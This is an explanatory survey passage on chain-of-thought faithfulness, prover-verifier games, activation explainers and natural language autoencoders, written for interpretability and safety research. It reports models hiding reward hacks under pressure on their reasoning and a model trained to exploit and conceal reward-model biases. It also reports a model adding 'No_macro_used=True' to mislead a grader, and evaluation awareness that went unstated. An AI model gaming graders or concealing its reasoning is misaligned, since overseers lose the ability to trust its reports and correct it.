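If chains of thought leave out important reasons, a developer might try to improve them through training, but training can also teach a model to leave more out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model became less open about using *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the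 tests but doesn't solve the problem.

A made-up example shows why such pressure can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4. A shortcut always passes and earns 1, but the grader subtracts 0.7 if the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.3 |
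| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty pay better than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut pays best of all.

During Google's training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

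If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

Google also ran a comparable experiment in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. After the decline, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

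Other training pressures can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, often includes a "KL penalty" for writing too differently from how the model did before this training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that with this penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while their chains of thought described genuine attempts to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would have described a genuine attempt, so that text drew the smallest penalty.

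In a talk titled *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn recommends putting as little pressure on the chain of thought as possible. In the reinforcement learning he describes, the grader looks only at the model's actions, not its reasoning, because otherwise the model might learn to trick the grader. He acknowledges that an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated written examples, put some pressure on the reasoning.

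Reasoning can be uninformative even when it is left ungraded. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues used rewards that taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Google's comparison shows only that grading the reasoning can make it less informative.

### One text for reasoning, another for readers

The model's reasons still have to be made readable, but a developer who grades the chain of thought for clarity or good conduct rewards the model for writing what the grader likes. The model may then hide its real reasons, as in Google's run. It may also solve fewer problems, since the reasoning steps that help it most may not be the clearest to a reader.

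The developer can instead let the model reason in one text that nobody grades, and have it or another model write a second text for readers. Graders can then demand clear presentation without interfering with the reasoning. The drawback is that the design is decoupled, because the second text comes after the answer and plays no part in producing it. Young's keyword counts show how much a final answer can omit even when the same model writes both texts. Anyone checking for improper influences still needs access to the first text.

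Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get both accuracy and clarity from a single text in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They then suggested training one model to reason as accurately as possible and another to turn its reasoning into a well-written proof. They expected this split to preserve accuracy, and warned that any pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

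### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to give correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers wanted *legible* solutions, in which a reader can spot any error. They distinguished legibility from explaining how the model reasoned. A legible solution to a problem about library books shows why the answer is 168, but the model may have found that number some other way. In Wick's terms, a legible solution is closer to a world explanation than to a decision explanation.

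To train for legibility, they adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It has three roles:

- The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

Training includes the sneaky prover because a verifier trained only on ordinary mistakes might reward a confident tone or a neat layout. Once the sneaky prover copies these features, they no longer help the verifier tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so it has to rely on features that are hard to fake in a wrong solution.

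Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, half of them correct. They train it on pairs of solutions to the same problem, raising

log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

where V is the verifier's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes the correct solution's score above the wrong one's. The researchers then train the provers against this verifier. Both provers are in fact one language model, and the prompt assigns its role. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the next verifier learns from these new deceptions.

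For the provers' reward, the researchers sample several solutions to a problem and subtract their average score from each one. Call the result V′.

| Role | Final answer | Reward if V′ is above 0 | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | correct | V′ | −1 |
| Helpful | wrong | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | correct | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | wrong | V′ | −1 |

A convincing solution earns a positive reward only if its answer suits the prover's role. An unconvincing one earns −1 whatever its answer, so the provers can't do well by ignoring the verifier. The researchers also tried a reward that ranked giving the right or wrong answer, depending on the role, above persuading the verifier. It worked less well, perhaps because the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

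Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds became better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers' training used no human judgments. In a pilot study that the researchers consider flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler.

The results depended on the size of the verifier, which in the main experiments had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

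### The legibility tax

After training, the helpful prover was about as legible as before and much more accurate. But its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

A loss of 20 points would rule out the method for many uses, but legibility may not account for all of it. Within each round, the helpful prover's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end. The researchers suggest this may be because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. They also had no principled way to stop the correctness-only training early, when the model might have been slightly less accurate but still readable. The prover also had to reason in the same text that the verifier scored, so the researchers say their estimate may be too pessimistic.

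### Kim and Lee's solver and translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built the two-model version. They train a *solver* s to give correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A *translator* τ receives the problem and the solver's full solution, and rewrites the solution as a clear proof. The proof must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A *sneaky translator* also receives the correct answer and writes a convincing proof of a different one. A small verifier v scores the proofs from 0 to 1.

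The game cannot change the solver, so the solver stays as accurate as it was. If the solver is wrong, a good translator will be wrong too. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of a checkable prover required every answer to be correct. Kim and Lee separate correctness from checkability, since a model can reasonably fail some problems and still give checkable proofs for the rest.

Their Theorem 1 is about an equilibrium of this game. The verifier first commits to a way of scoring proofs, knowing that both translators will respond as well as they can. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing strategy. The theorem states that the players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

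- **Faithfulness:** for every problem x, the translator's final answer is the same as the solver's.
- **Completeness:** whenever the translator's answer is correct, the verifier gives its proof a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every possible text with a wrong final answer.

The argument for soundness is that if some text with a wrong answer could score above 0, the sneaky translator would find and use it, and the verifier would then be making a mistake that a better verifier could avoid. Faithfulness follows because the theorem assumes a reward that always ranks a matching answer above a different one, however convincing the proofs are.

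All three conditions apply only to final answers, not to the steps. A verifier that already knew every answer could ignore the steps, so a translator that wrote only "168" would meet the conditions. The steps matter in practice only because a small verifier can't solve the problems alone and needs help from the proof. The theorem also assumes that a perfect verifier is available and that the translators always find their best response, which real training doesn't guarantee.

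### The reward when the solver is wrong

In the theorem, the translator earns more for a more convincing proof even when the solver's answer is wrong, so both translators then try to fool the verifier. For the actual training, Kim and Lee changed this. They sample four proofs for each problem and rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the result v′. For a proof that matches the solver's answer and has an above-average score,

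reward = (2c − 1) · v′

where c is 1 if the solver is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The bracket is therefore +1 or −1, and the reward changes sign when the solver is wrong. A proof with a different answer from the solver's, or with a score no better than average, earns −2.

The table works through an invented case in which all four proofs match the solver's answer.

| Proof | Raw verifier score | v′ | Reward if solver is correct | Reward if solver is wrong |
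|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.26 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| B | 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| C | 0 | −0.63 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1.26 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is correct, the most convincing proof does best. When the solver is wrong, B does best and the two least convincing proofs, C and D, do worst, even though an unconvincing proof would warn the reader. With four proofs, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average proof always earns more than −2. The change of sign discourages the most persuasive proofs of wrong answers, but the translator still gains by being more convincing than average. During use, the translator also isn't told whether the solver was right, so it can make its proof less convincing only if it detects a problem in the solver's working.

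### Results of the split

Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion weights, for the solver and translator, and a model with 1.5 billion weights for the verifier. They trained on grade-school maths problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, in the style of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

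The translator's answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases, so they differed on about two problems. The pair therefore had almost no legibility tax, while the single prover scored nearly 35 points lower than the solver.

The high match rate is not very impressive, because the translator's prompt contained the solver's final answer and told the translator to end with it. The translator only had to copy a number to preserve the solver's accuracy. It is more difficult to establish whether the proofs were easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them with human readers. They observe that the proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

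One example suggests that a shorter proof can be worse. The problem was to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. Before the game, the translator included both steps. After eight rounds, it gave the 42 books and the 126 books and then wrote "Answer: 168" without the addition. The sneaky translator's final version gave the same two numbers and answered 126. The honest and deceptive proofs differed meaningfully only in the last number, so a reader had to work out the missing step to tell which was right. The training did not prevent this, though a single example can't show how often it happens.

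The comparison with the single prover also favours the split. That prover had to begin its proof immediately, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the gap. Their version of the single-prover method differed from the original in its models, its training algorithm and the verifier's training objective, and they stopped it after four rounds instead of eight. A fairer comparison would use one model that reasons freely and then writes a proof, with the verifier scoring only the proof. If that model did as well as the solver and translator together, the benefit would come from separating the reasoning from the proof rather than from using two models.

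Both versions of the game need training problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether an answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues point out that some judgments, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words. Today's leading models solve nearly all grade-school maths problems, so neither study shows how large the tax would be for them on harder work.

### Matching answers and matching reasons

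Kim and Lee use "faithfulness" to mean output agreement, measured on final answers. They prompt the translator to use "the exact same reasoning" as the solver, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. Like Rex, the translator receives information about the solver's reasoning but can still reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

Suppose the solver makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out, so it still reaches the correct answer, 168. A faithful translation would show both errors, but a translator that writes a correct derivation instead still gets full marks for faithfulness and will probably convince the verifier. The reader accepts the correct answer but also wrongly concludes that the solver can do arithmetic, and may trust it on the next problem, where the errors don't cancel.

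The corrected proof, like RIETO's second opinion on a lathe plan, helps a reader check the answer but not decide whether to rely on the solver. Even a translation that closely follows the solver's text would be a secondhand explanation, since the solver's chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers could measure how closely a translator follows the solver by editing the solver's text. They could change 3 × 42 = 126 to 3 × 42 = 116, leave the final answer at 168, and ask for a new translation. If the translator repeats the error in the new proof or points it out, it is describing the text it received. If it writes 126 without mentioning the error, it has solved the problem again.

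## Explaining a model from its internal activity: should the explainer be the same model?

Kim and Lee's translator works from text that the solver wrote, so it can't report a reason the solver left out. An explanation model could instead work from the solver's activations. These may hold information missing from the written reasoning, but they are lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can read. Several groups have therefore trained language models to turn them into sentences. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it, so the explainer can start out identical to the model it explains. Researchers disagree about whether that helps, and why.

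### Putting an activation in the place of a word

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before its first layer. Each layer reads the vectors and adds to them, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. A vector from the middle of this stream has the same form as a token's initial vector, so researchers can put it where a token's vector would go.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call the model under study the *target* and the model that describes it the *explainer*. They train an explainer as follows:

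1. Choose a direction v in the target's residual stream at layer ℓ. An activation can point more or less strongly in this direction.
2. Get a description E of v by other means. Usually a language model looks at the texts on which v is most active and states what they have in common. If v is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", E might be "city names".
3. Ask the explainer what v represents, with v itself inserted into the prompt as if it were a word.
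4. Adjust the explainer's weights to make E a more likely answer, by minimising −log p(E | v, ℓ).

After training on enough examples, the explainer can describe directions that nobody has labelled. The design is decoupled because the target's weights stay fixed and the explanation doesn't affect the target's output. Even an explainer that starts as a copy of the target becomes a slightly different model during training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

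### Three kinds of question

Li and colleagues trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a target.

The researchers asked the explainers what each feature represents. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions, few of which are active at once. The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training and on full activations, which mix many features and were not in the training data.

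The explainer had to predict the effect of changing some of a model's activations. For example, a model given "Paris is the capital of" continues with "France". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed to something else, such as "Italy".

*What happens without this part of the input?* The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

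The labels for the last two questions come from experiments on the target, so they record what affected its output. A feature description is weaker evidence about the computation because it records which texts activate a feature, and the target might not use that feature when it answers.

### Five explainers for one target

For the feature question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. The researchers trained five explainers: a copy of the target, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, a version of the target trained further to follow instructions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An unrelated model can't use the target's vectors directly, so for Qwen3-8B and the 70B model the researchers added a linear map that converts the target's vectors into the explainer's. They usually started the map with random numbers and trained it along with the explainer.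 For one version of the 70B explainer, they first trained the map to match the two models' activations on the same texts.

The first column of scores shows a language model's rating of how closely the explainer's description matched the existing one. Full activations had no existing descriptions, so a second model read the explainer's description and predicted where in a text the vector would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

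| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

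The copy also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3-8B, whose final score was much lower, reached 46% of it.

For the other two questions, the main experiments compared two trained explainers of Qwen3-8B, a copy of the model itself and Llama-3.1-8B. The copy predicted the exact result of changing an activation in 64.0% of cases and of removing a hint in 83.4%, compared with 54.1% and 58.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% and 8.9%. It predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that about half of the answers changed. This fits the earlier finding that chains of thought often leave out hints. Models seem to need training to describe how a hint influences them.

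### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of *privileged access*, the advantage a model may have over other models in explaining its own computation. A copy of the target does explain it better than an unrelated model does, but the results don't show that the explainer has to be the target itself.

Llama-3-8B, a separate model with its own weights, scored within half a point of the copy on full activations and slightly higher on held-out features. It has the same architecture as the target and very similar training, and its activations on the same texts are almost the same (97% similar by one of the researchers' measures). When the researchers repeated the feature test on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the target's instruction-trained sibling scored 57.1 and the copy 43.5. These results suggest that an explainer doesn't have to be the same model as its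 target. Explainers generally did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's.

The 70B model's results suggest the same conclusion. Training the map beforehand raised the model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, even though the model gained no self-knowledge.

The weakest explainers also scored lower than methods that don't train the explainer. Looking up the most similar training feature and repeating its description scored 38.9, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. Qwen3-8B was only six points behind the copy on held-out features, so it had learned to describe the kind of vector it saw in training, but it failed on unfamiliar ones. A copy of the target already has layers that process such vectors, which probably explains why even the untrained copy scored 43.3. That score is inflated, though, because it takes the best of five attempts.

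Resemblance may also explain the hint results. In that experiment, the explainer received only the question and the hint, with no activations. It could ignore the hint, answer the question itself, and report that answer as its prediction. A copy of Qwen3-8B will usually give the same answer as Qwen3-8B, so the prediction would usually be right without any access to the original model's internal activity.

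*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider who has the target's weights can train a copy with just as little computation, so the copy's advantage doesn't meet this standard. The distinction hardly matters to engineers, because the best starting point for an explainer is still the model itself or a close relative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, still lists privileged access among the field's hypotheses.

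### Explanations that predict behaviour

A model can also explain itself in ordinary text, without anyone inserting vectors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a 45-year-old man with chest pain has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers define

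normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictor's error that explanations remove. If they raise its accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers also asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. These helped the predictors less than the model's own explanations did, even when the other model was stronger.

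Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Resemblance could again explain much of the result. Suppose one model relies heavily on age when it judges heart disease, and another relies on cholesterol. Each will probably mention that factor when it explains an answer. The first model's explanation will then predict its own next answer better than the second model's explanation will, even if neither has any record of how it reached its last answer. The researchers also varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation that comes first can influence the answer, as a chain of thought can.

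The measure is also limited because an explanation that cites the wrong feature could still help a predictor. The pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features, and features in real records are correlated. This correlation is why the surrogate that cited income matched 95% of the lender's decisions, even though the lender used postcodes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

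Other studies have found no advantage from self-access. Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Models did this no better than other models reading the same text. The test is hard because temperature is applied after the network has finished its computation, so the network's activations don't contain the setting itself. A model could still have an advantage, since it can compare the chosen words with the ones it had rated as likely. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) addressed resemblance between models by comparing nearly identical ones. The researchers found no evidence that a model's answers about grammar and likely words predicted its own internal probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

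### The reporter problem

Li and colleagues could check their explainers' answers against the right ones, which they got by experimenting on the target. No such experiment exists for some questions that people most want to ask. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains this difficulty with an imaginary vault.

A computer system protects a diamond by controlling a vault's doors and machinery. A *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People then choose the actions whose forecast footage looks best. One sequence lets a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera, so the forecast footage looks perfect. But a predictor good enough to forecast that footage would probably represent the theft somewhere in its activations.

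To get at this knowledge, the designers train a *reporter*, an explanation model that receives the predictor's activations and the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds there.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

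| Case | Camera shows | Truth | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: quiet night | diamond | present | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: clumsy theft | empty stand | stolen | no | no | no |
| In use: theft with a picture | diamond | stolen | yes | no | yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the last case. People would label that case wrongly, so the training data can't include it with the right label. If thieves fooled the labellers in 50 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator would disagree with 50 labels and the human simulator with none, so training would favour the simulator.

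With more cameras and expert guards, people could label more thefts correctly, but the reporter could learn to simulate those better-informed people and would still miss thefts too clever for them to detect. Christiano and colleagues also considered training methods that favour simple reporters or those that need little computation. However, a powerful predictor may represent the world in terms very unlike human ones, and translating them could be more complicated, or take more computation, than imitating a person. They look for methods that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Yoshua Bengio instead proposes changing the predictor so that its hypotheses are already sentences.

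Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score because they did not match the existing label. Poor labels accounted for about 43% of these, and mistakes by the explainer for only 27%. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its official label mentioned technical and computational terms, while the explainer correctly described phrases that express a contrast. This result is mildly encouraging because it shows that an explainer can learn from faulty labels without repeating their faults. But errors like this one look haphazard, which makes them hard to learn. A reporter can easily learn a consistent mistake, such as the one made by people who trust a camera.

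### Learning descriptions without labels

Researchers can avoid human answers altogether by judging a description on whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed this method at the AI company Anthropic. It uses two models that both start as copies of the target. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a short text z, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into a vector, AR(z). Training reduces

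L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the text and always guessed the average. For three Claude models, scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that the score compares vectors, not claims.

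A version of the human simulator is possible here. The reconstructor contains the target's early and middle layers, so if the verbaliser quoted the text that the target had read, the reconstructor could process the same words and produce nearly the same activation. A reader would learn about the input but nothing about how the target had processed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, but descriptions were limited to about 500 tokens and the activations often came from longer texts, so the verbaliser often couldn't quote the whole text.

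A related tool is the *activation oracle*, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a lightly retrained version of the target that answers a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. The question makes it easier to investigate a chosen topic, but it also suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions they put to their own trained oracles, scores moved by about 10% in either direction. They prefer unprompted descriptions. If a verbaliser mentions Russian on its own, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

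### How researchers check the descriptions

A good reconstruction score can't establish that a description is true, so researchers use several other tests. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

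Tests with known answers check whether a description includes facts the activation should encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one classification test). The researchers acknowledge that a language model reading only the original text would probably do well on all these tests. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this problem for earlier verbalisers, which could pass common benchmarks without access to the target's internals. It also found that their descriptions often reflected information from the verbaliser rather than the target.

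Editing a description gives better evidence about the computation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Even so, the plan in the description had a causal link to the next line.

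Outside evidence can also confirm a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

Many claims are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

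Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes a new training objective that slows this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model silently made something up. Every test score improved early in training, but long training could lower some scores. Developers therefore can't rely on the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

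*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the scores themselves easier to interpret. Activations from unrelated texts can resemble each other, so a reconstruction may look accurate by chance. The correction is

adjusted score = (similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

With a chance level of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 gives an adjusted score of only 0.5. The study also checks whether each claim in a description is true of the activation. It explicitly does not test whether the target went on to use that information, which faithfulness to the computation would require.

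Simpler tools can help check a verbaliser's explanations. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) applies a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts the model represents there. Its readout is less expressive than a verbaliser's sentences, but a linear map has much less capacity to produce a fabricated explanation.

### Auditing and monitoring

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their verbaliser on a model whose training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias, for example, favoured recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the verbaliser could work out the cause of this behaviour without seeing any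 of the training data. Giving the auditor a sparse autoencoder instead did not reliably help.

The verbaliser had started as a copy of the secretive model, so its weights held traces of the same documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the name might have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory. The description is useful either way to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. To explain why the model gave a particular answer, though, the auditor needs to know that the name came from the activation, because a fact the verbaliser remembered may have played no part in that answer. The copy did reveal the motive that the target had learned to hide, perhaps because its new training rewarded it only for describing activations fully. This eases the worry that a copy used as the explainer would hide the same things as the target.

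Anthropic found a similar case when it checked Claude Mythos Preview before release. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small routines that automate steps. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Its output did not explain why. The verbaliser described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

Anthropic now gives more weight to catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could help within about 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported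 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety evaluations show why these tools are useful and why they should be used with caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. They found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also found them in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The share of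 transcripts with such descriptions fell or stayed the same on all 11.

But in one evaluation, which tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. A monitor that read only the activations would therefore have missed suspicions that the model had written out. The 50 sampled tokens usually fell outside the short passage where the model expressed suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. Sampling every token would take a lot of compute, since each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens.

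## Building named concepts into a language model

Designers can name concepts before training and make the model compute its output from variables with those names. A verbaliser's description, by contrast, plays no part in the target's computation, so researchers have to check afterwards whether it is true. Named variables are easy to build into a scorecard for loan applications, but a language model needs thousands of them, and its designers must also stop the network from bypassing them. Guide Labs, a start-up that builds such models, reports doing this in a model with eight billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy.

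### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It has two parts:

x → φ → c → ψ → y

The network φ turns the input x into a list of concept values c, and ψ computes the output y from c alone. In the original version, ψ is a weighted sum.

Suppose φ reads a chest scan and gives "fluid in the lungs" a value of 0.9, "enlarged heart" 0.8 and "broken rib" 0.1. Then ψ computes a score for heart failure,

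3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 = 4.3

and raises an alarm if the score is above 3. A radiologist who sees that the supposed fluid is only a fold of skin can set its value to 0. The score drops to 1.6 and the alarm stops.

Training reduces two losses together:

L = prediction loss(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(φ(x), c)

The prediction loss penalises wrong diagnoses, and the concept loss, weighted by λ, penalises wrong concept values. Without the concept loss, the variable called "fluid" could contain anything that helped the diagnosis. The concept loss requires every training scan to have labels for fluid, heart size and ribs as well as a diagnosis.

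### Lost information and leaks

A strict bottleneck often loses accuracy, as Gao and colleagues note, because ψ never receives anything the concept list leaves out, such as a faint shadow on the scan. The problem is worse for language, because a list good enough to predict the next word would have to cover grammar, spelling, facts and style as well as topics.

One remedy is to give each concept a vector instead of a single number, so that "fluid" can also record how much fluid there is and where. Another is to add a side channel z of unnamed variables. Both let more information through but make it harder to know what the named variables mean.

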